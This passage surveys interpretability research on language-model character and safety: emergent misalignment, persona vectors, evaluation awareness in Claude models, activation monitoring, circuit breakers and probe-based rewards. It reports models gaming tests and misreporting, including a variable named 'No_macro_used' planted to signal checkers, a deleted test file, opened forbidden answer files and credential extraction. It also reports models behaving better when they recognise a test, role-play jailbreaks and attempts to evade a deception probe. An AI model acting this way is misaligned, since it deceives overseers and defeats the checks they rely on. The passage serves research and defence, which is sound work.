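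The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around refusals by assigning the model a role. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

The rise in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. It also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

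A small amount of good data quickly reversed the broad misalignment. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But after longer retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. Unrelated good data therefore seem to suppress a model's broad misalignment without fully removing the narrow behaviour it was originally trained on.

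In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They picked 126 features whose descriptions looked relevant, and steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. Steering with a feature for harmful personas made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. In the other three models, the selected features produced misaligned answers only 2.2 to 4.6 per cent of the time on average, but features chosen at random did so no more than 0.2 per cent of the time.

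The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature with the strongest effect failed to repair models trained on different subjects. A feature can evidently produce bad behaviour without being the one that fine-tuning used. Strengthening the model's normal character sometimes worked better. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, raising a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

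### Directions from different training data

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different sets of bad data develop nearly the same misalignment direction. They computed each direction by subtracting a model's average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Most cosine similarities between the directions were above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from other misaligned models made those models behave better.

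Their datasets all consisted of advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added other kinds of data, including insecure code and a set of answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content. The table shows the average similarity between directions from two versions of the same model, each trained on one dataset.

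| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

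Low similarity does not by itself prove that the mechanisms differ, since some of the 11 refusal directions also had low similarity but similar effects. The removal experiment is better evidence. An Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. Perhaps the medical model's activations were on the aligned side of the insecure-code direction, so setting that component to zero removed something that had limited its misalignment.

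This is one experiment on one model, but it shows that a developer can't assume a direction found in one misaligned model will repair another. The models may still share some internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the directions to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention layers. At three places that the fine-tuned models had in common, activations from one model could partly replace those from another.

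### Persona vectors

The misalignment directions come from models that have already gone wrong. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, start from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (to make things up). The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model turns the description into opposed instructions, some asking for the trait and some for its opposite, and writes questions that should bring out the difference.
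2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A language model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't show the requested behaviour.
3. The researchers subtract the average activation for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it, as in the French and English example.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used a version with eight instructions on each side and 15 questions. They kept answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence, which left about 200 answers on each side.

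Researchers can monitor a model's character by computing the component of new activations along the persona vector. A rise in the average component after fine-tuning indicates that the model's character has shifted. Researchers can also use this measurement to screen data before training. If the answers in a dataset score higher for sycophancy than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic.

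The vectors seem to form early in training and persist. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from very early stages of training still steered the finished chat version of Apertus 8B. They can also survive harmful fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to the model after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Depending on the steering method, the score on an honesty test rose from 46 per cent to 75 or 79 per cent, above its level before the fine-tuning. The misalignment rate fell only from 41 per cent to 24 or 21 per cent, so dishonesty accounted for at most part of the misalignment.

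According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard extraction procedure doesn't work for some traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model can supply the missing direction.

### Adding a trait in order to prevent it

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the model's component along the sycophancy vector is 0, but fitting the training answers requires a component of 3. Ordinary training would change the weights until the component reached 3. If the researchers add the 3 units, the weights don't need to change to supply them, and the component returns to 0 when the researchers stop. Chen and Arditi recommended the method partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

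Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked for other effects in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the original procedure to extract the vectors. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the trait scores rose to between 89 and 100 per cent. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest preventative steering, and how steering with the hallucination vector affected the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark.

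| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

MMLU scores varied by no more than about 2 percentage points as the steering strength changed, so the method preserved general ability. But it only partly prevented the traits, and the hallucination vector affected responses to harmful requests more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, and adding the vector counteracted much of that weakening.

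Other side effects were unwelcome. Preventative steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests in Llama from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. In the larger Qwen model, it raised compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark from 42 to 59 per cent, though results on a third benchmark improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

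Subtracting the vector while a model answers is a simpler alternative. In the original models, this reduced the trait scores to below 6 per cent. Coherence stayed above 89 per cent except in Llama, where steering against hallucination lowered it to 40 per cent. But these models had not been trained to show the traits, so the results don't show which method would work better on a model that had been.

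### The assistant axis

A persona vector measures one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead asked where a chat model's usual character lies among the characters it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 275 roles that ranged from editor to ghost. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers in which the model didn't take on the role, then averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for that role.

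They then looked for the direction along which these vectors varied most. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lay at one end, close to the models' default character, and bards and ghosts lay at the other. The roles were arranged along it in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. For their experiments, they used a simpler direction that points almost the same way:

assistant axis = mean(default answers) − mean(role vectors)

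Steering models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim another identity. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis seems to predate chat training. Without that training, models steered towards the same end of the axis described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Chat training may therefore build the assistant partly from human characters that the model has already learned.

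Lu and colleagues studied how character changes during a conversation by having other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. The apparent gradual drift may therefore be mostly a response to increasingly unusual messages. The drift may also be related to the way Gemma's factuality directions changed with its role.

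Distance from the assistant end was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52). Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon persona gave more harmful answers.

### Limiting activations on the axis

Lu and colleagues used a limit on activations to keep models near their usual character. If u is the unit direction towards the assistant and τ is the limit, then

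a′ = a − min(a·u − τ, 0)u

This method is called activation capping, although it sets a minimum, τ, on an activation's component along a direction u. If u = (1,0) and τ = 2, an activation of (0.5,3) becomes (2,3), while (3,3) stays the same because its component along u is already above the minimum. Ordinary steering would change both activations.

They applied the limit at eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. On prompts that assigned a harmful role, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Many harmful answers remained, because without the limit these prompts had succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A 60 per cent reduction from a rate of 80 per cent, for example, leaves 32 per cent. The researchers also used these tests to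 choose the layers and the limit, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

With capping, in replayed conversations, Qwen stopped encouraging a user's delusions, and Llama recognised a user's distress instead of endorsing suicidal thoughts. However, the limit was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so capping probably changes many of them slightly. The tests did not include reasoning models or the most capable models.

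### A compliant character and refusal

Zhong and Li tested whether character affects refusal by adding a persona vector for compliance to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, this vector had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel refusal. It still cut Llama's refusals of 313 forbidden requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent, but it made 56 per cent of the replies degenerate (for example, incoherent), and only 42 per cent counted as real compliance. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69 to 32 per cent.

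To find out where this happened, Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back to Llama at different layers while the compliance vector was active. Refusals rose to only 2.6 per cent when they added it at layer 14, but to 42.8 per cent at layer 22 and 65.5 per cent at layers 22 and 24 together. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but that a compliant character prevents later layers from expressing it.

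They consider their strongest evidence to be that removing the compliance direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8 per cent. But they had also added the vector at layer 20, so this largely removed what they had put in. Removing the direction at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9 per cent, while removing a random direction there had no effect. The layer 22 result is more informative, but the residual stream carries the added vector forward, so removing the direction there still partly undoes the original change.

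The experiment therefore shows that artificially pushing a model towards compliance can override refusal. This leaves open whether ordinary refusals depend on character, though the success of role-playing prompts in Lu and colleagues' study makes that plausible. Compliance is also an odd example of a character trait, because a compliant character is almost by definition one that doesn't refuse.

### One character or many habits

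Steering in both directions can't show whether a trait is a single concept. Suppose a model has three unrelated bad habits, each with its own coordinate, and fine-tuning raises all three from 0 to 1. The difference between the average activations before and after fine-tuning is then (1, 1, 1). Adding this vector to the original model produces all three habits, and removing its direction from the fine-tuned model eliminates them, so the three habits look like one trait. But if a different fine-tuning raises only the first habit, giving (1, 0, 0), removing the same direction leaves two-thirds of that habit and pushes the other two coordinates below zero, to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33).

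The differences between fine-tuned models seem to reflect several traits rather than a single malicious character. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and that no single feature reproduced any model's pattern. Steering with the toxic persona feature made a model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Vetter and colleagues also found several distinct features, including one for delusions of grandeur and one for strict rules about gender.

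Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the bad training data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, closer prompts received more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

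The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. The pattern also doesn't rule out a persona, since fine-tuning might teach a model to adopt one mainly in situations that resemble the training data. To test this, Li and colleagues told models directly to be evil, and the average correlation was only −0.08. But that average combines −0.66 for Olmo with +0.69 for Gemma, so the contrast with fine-tuning doesn't hold for every model.

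The best evidence for a common structure comes from Nadaf, who looked for it before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 14B twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as cautious, so any differences in the activations had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference. The subspaces formed by these directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

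Removing this shared structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding it to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. The structure has several dimensions, so it could contain multiple related traits rather than one.

However, removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The intervention may therefore have prevented misalignment by blocking this learning, which would make it much less useful to a developer who wants to keep the rest of what fine-tuning teaches. Editing the weights after training didn't solve the problem either. In the most precise attempt, the model became misaligned again at the same steering strength as before the edit, and about 97 per cent of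 the structure that carried the effect had re-formed inside the subspace Nadaf had cleared.

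## Evaluation awareness and other unspoken concepts in frontier models

Most of the experiments on character used open models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic also looks for internal concepts in its own commercial models before releasing them, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany each release. The concept it has followed most closely is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

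Developers test for misbehaviour by staging situations. For example, they may give a model a set of company emails that offer it a chance to blackmail someone. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will look better than its behaviour in real use. Let q be the share of scenarios it recognises, r its rate of misbehaviour in those, and m its rate in the scenarios it takes to be real. Then

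measured rate = q × r + (1 − q) × m

If q = 0.8, r = 0 and m = 5 per cent, the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests, a fifth of the rate to expect in real use.

Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations, according to a system card passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The model often wrote that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised many of them without saying so. Counting such remarks therefore gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognised a test, and estimating the rest requires looking at its activations.

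### Suppressing the concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how researchers found the concept without deciding in advance what to look for. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the finished model and on an earlier version from the same training run, then ranked the features by how much more active they had become on misalignment tests. The features that rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. On one set of tests, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being in a test can't explain that rise.

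They added six other features and four directions made by subtracting one prompt's activation from another's. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each of these 14 directions at every token. The table shows how often the model misbehaved with and without this steering, and the rate for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

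| Test | Mentions a test | Misbehaves normally | Misbehaves with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9% | About 11% |
| 50 cases of research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the staged temptations, steering along any of the 14 directions reduced mentions of testing, but only some of them caused misbehaviour. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features with the same strength. This reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The control is a better comparison for the feature directions than for the prompt-pair directions, which the researchers had not adjusted to a common length. The 9 per cent figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers chose steering strengths to make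 effects easy to see.

In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed one of the test-related directions, it deleted them. Unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to its refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have made it reason less well.

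The researchers tested whether the features matter without steering, using 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Suppressing the concept can change what the model does, but natural variation in the features' activity explains little of the variation in behaviour.

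Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2023 Othello study, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that years of work on reverse-engineering networks contributed nothing in this case. He credits the success to subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. The system card supports him only in part. In longer tests, where another model played the user, the direction given by the simple difference between "fictional" and "real" and the autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The autoencoder had also first led the researchers to fakeness, and Nanda himself considers autoencoders useful for this kind of exploratory work.

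### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere, according to passages of the card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The card gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would do the same with real users, and suppression disables a working safeguard and makes the model look worse than it is.

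Anthropic estimated how often Claude Mythos Preview (2026) recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers mainly used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe a single activation in words. They first removed scenarios that told the model outright that it was in a test. They then applied the verbalizer just before each reply and checked whether its description mentioned an evaluation.

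The model showed no sign of awareness in 83.0 per cent of replies, showed ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent, and seemed aware in 7.6 per cent. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, splits that 7.6 per cent into 6.5 per cent with awareness only in the activations, 0.8 per cent only in the text, and 0.3 per cent in both. The rate is higher when counted by conversation, with unspoken awareness appearing at some point in 28.7 per cent of separate conversations.

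For comparison, the researchers ran the verbalizer on 465 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used the model for programming. It described an evaluation in seven of about 2,700 replies, or roughly 0.3 per cent. This control is useful, but the programming sessions differ from the tests in subject as well as in being real. One of the tests involved a bank customer who seemed to be considering suicide, and the verbalizer described it as a safety test. Measuring how often it would describe a genuine crisis this way would require records of genuine crises. Anthropic notes that false readings could be more common in high-stakes real use.

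The researchers also built an ordinary probe from prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, although both were meant to measure the same concept. The figure of 7.6 per cent is therefore a rough estimate.

In the suppression experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, researchers used directions for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The random controls were better matched than before, as they came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure but an irrelevant difference in meaning, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with users' misuse. It had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10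 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### More suspicion in later models

Newer models mention tests more often. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also said that Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, showed significant awareness of tests and significant reasoning about grading, and that the model did not always state these thoughts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

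Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that the latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a safety test using a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running programs), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement could come from recognising the test, but the two percentages alone can't show how much.

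### Transgression and calm

Anthropic used the same methods on Mythos Preview to study concepts other than being tested. In one session, an early version of the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a programming task, so it tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the attempt, but the model continued.

Steering towards this feature made the model search for credentials less, because it stopped and refused. Steering away also reduced the searching, because the model never considered the idea and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the bad behaviour, and stronger steering then suppressed it. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the act and its wrongness, so weak steering makes the idea more available and strong steering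 triggers refusal. A developer steering with such a feature would have to test each setting to learn whether it increased or reduced the bad behaviour.

Steering the model towards emotions like "peaceful" or "relaxed" unexpectedly made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, activity along the positive-emotion directions also tended to be higher before a destructive action.

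These concepts were not very stable over the model's later training. Steering with a given feature often had different effects on versions of the model from different points in that training, so the researchers had trouble tracing changes in behaviour to changes in any feature's activity.

### Words a model is disposed to say

The experiments so far looked for particular concepts. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to list whatever concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

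Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that says how much each output of a calculation would change if one nudged each input slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and the output is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one, t′. The lens averages these tables:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all pairs of tokens in 1,000 varied texts. Researchers combine J(ℓ) with the table that converts the final activation into word scores, which gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. To read an activation, they rank the tokens by how strongly the activation promotes them.

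The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose there are two coordinates, and in one text, nudging the first raises the score for "soccer" by 3 and nudging the second raises it by 4. In another text, the effects are 1 and −4. The average is (2, 0). Only the first coordinate generally makes the model more likely to say "soccer", so the lens gives the second no weight.

Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from so few directions with non-negative weights. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

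They compare this small part of the model's activity with the global workspace, a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a few results become available to all of them. According to the theory, a person can report and reason with only those results.

### Testing the workspace

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials.

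To test whether other directions for the same concepts would work equally well, the researchers made ordinary concept directions by subtracting averages, then split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at equal strength. When they also held the relevant lens readings fixed in later layers, swapping the remainder had no effect.

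This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link to verbal reports follows from the definition. Their other results are more informative. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with complex reasoning.

They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, though the training had not covered that behaviour. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the lens during these conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

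The lens offers a second way to look for evaluation awareness. During tests of Sonnet 4.5, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model's text expressed no such suspicion, and removing these representations could make the model behave badly. These findings agree with the suppression results in the system card, though both come from the same company and the same model.

A monitor based on the lens would miss some concepts that the model uses. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked to name that word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens as it read. When it was asked only to continue the passage, "adjective" never appeared, though the model correctly supplied one, so it had used the property without making it available for report. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, although the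 researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They also don't claim that it has the brain's architecture, since a transformer has no clearly separate input processors and no loops within a single pass through its layers. Anthropic published invited responses to the paper, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They mention that the paper was still changing while they wrote their response, partly because of their questions.

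### Activations described in sentences

A list of words can be hard to interpret. "Fake" and "email" might mean that the email is fraudulent or that the whole scenario is staged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method that produces full sentences instead. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text. One language model, the verbalizer, describes the activation. A second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the two are trained together on many activations and scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

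This score does not directly require the description to be true. Suppose an activation represents a suspicious bank transfer, and the verbalizer writes "a suspicious transfer to a bank in Chicago". If the reconstructor has learned to ignore city names, the invented city does not lower the score. The researchers report that the descriptions became more informative during training, although they had optimised only for reconstruction. But Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the layer, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. Some confirmation comes from specific examples in which editing a description and converting it back into an activation changed the model's output in a way that fitted the edit.

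The Mythos Preview card relies on such a description to interpret the model's behavior in one task. Anthropic told the model to complete the task without using macros (small automated scripts), but the model used them and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbalizer described the variable as a signal to checkers and a possible attempt to avoid detection.

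In another case the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its descriptions were so consistent, and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature.

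Consistency helps against random errors, but not against a bias that affects every description. The verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, so it may share the model's habits of interpretation. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly points out that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. In the second case, the instructions mentioned rewards for passing tests, and the activations may have carried that information without the model considering what a grader would do. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's behavior in either case.

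### Models told to control their own activations

All these methods would be less useful for monitoring if a model could change its internal concepts at will. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the top word in the lens at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at later layers.

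Suppressing a concept was harder. When told to ignore a concept, the model represented it much more weakly than when told to concentrate on it, but more strongly than when the concept wasn't mentioned. The researchers compare this with people who are told not to think of a white bear. They also report that, outside the J-space, similar instructions did not change how the model represented the text, so a monitor that reads activity there might be harder to influence.

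Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had found a similar effect in 2025, and a replication extended it to 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. Even the smallest model represented a word more strongly when told to think about it. The effect showed no clear trend with model size, which suggests a simple mechanism. The instruction may just mark words as worth attending to, without the model having any knowledge of its own states.

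The replication also tested whether this control could defeat a deception probe. Researchers told Qwen3 32B to answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly and to hide this, and its accuracy fell from 74 to 22 per cent. They then told it that someone was reading its activations with a deception probe, and asked it to keep the probe's score as low as possible. Its accuracy was 21 per cent, and the probe detected the deception as well as before. Qwen3 14B also failed to evade the probe.

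For now, a model seems better at adding a concept to its activations than at removing one. That could confuse a monitor, since a strong reading for "deception" might come from a model that is merely thinking about the word. The evasion test also used only instructions, on two models with no practice at avoiding a probe.

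## Training with and against internal concepts

The Qwen models failed to evade the deception probe when they were only instructed to do so. Training puts stronger pressure on a model because it adjusts the weights over many steps to lower the loss or raise the reward. A developer can use some of this training to target an internal concept, hoping to stop the associated behaviour.

### Circuit breakers

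Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves in place the internal activity that would produce a harmful answer if an attacker got past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disable that activity. "Circuit breakers" refers to the electrical safety device, not to circuits in the interpretability sense.

The method uses two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations that the model should handle as before. A frozen copy of the original model supplies an activation h for each text, and h′ is the activation in the model under training. For harmful text, training minimises

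rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

and for ordinary text it minimises the distance between the two activations:

retain loss = |h − h′|

Suppose the original activation for a harmful passage is (3,4). At the start h′ is the same, so the cosine similarity is 1. If training turns h′ to (−4,3), which is at right angles to the original, the loss is 0, and turning it further doesn't reduce the loss. The later layers then receive an activation they can't use to continue the passage, so the model tends to refuse or produce nonsense. Training starts with only the rerouting loss, then gradually increases the weight on the retain loss until the two count equally.

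The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. It also shows their scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10. Adversarial training means training a model on examples of attacks.

| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
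| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

Adversarial training did better in only two of the ten conditions, one of which was the attack used in that training. These figures probably overstate how well circuit breakers protect models. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reports breaking circuit-breaker models every time when the attacker has unusually deep access, but acknowledges that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks.

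The rerouting loss also can't show whether the harmful content has been removed. Rotating the representation by 90 degrees fully minimizes the loss but preserves all the information, and other layers could in principle learn to read the content in its new direction.

### A forbidden answer file

Goodfire, the company whose steering tool did worse than prompting, reported in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) that rewarding a model according to probe readings reduced hallucinations, and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues applied the idea to cheating in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

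Qwen3.5-9B had to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. The exact number was in a separate file, which the model was told not to open. A correct solution after n tries earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earned nothing, whether or not the model had opened the file.

The researchers trained a probe on the original model's activations at moments when it made permitted or forbidden tool calls. During training the model made 32 attempts at a time. For each attempt they took the probe's highest reading, M, and changed the reward to

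adjusted reward = reward − 0.4 × (M − average M) / standard deviation of M

Suppose two attempts both solve the puzzle at the first try. The one that opens the file has a reading one standard deviation above the average, so its reward falls from 1 to 0.6. The other has a reading one standard deviation below, so its reward rises to 1.4. (The factor of 0.4 shrinks when the 32 rewards are nearly equal.)

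They also tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the solution. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on number puzzles | Opens file (numbers) | Solves honestly (numbers) | Opens file (chess) | Solves honestly (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Reward with probe penalty | Near 0% | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

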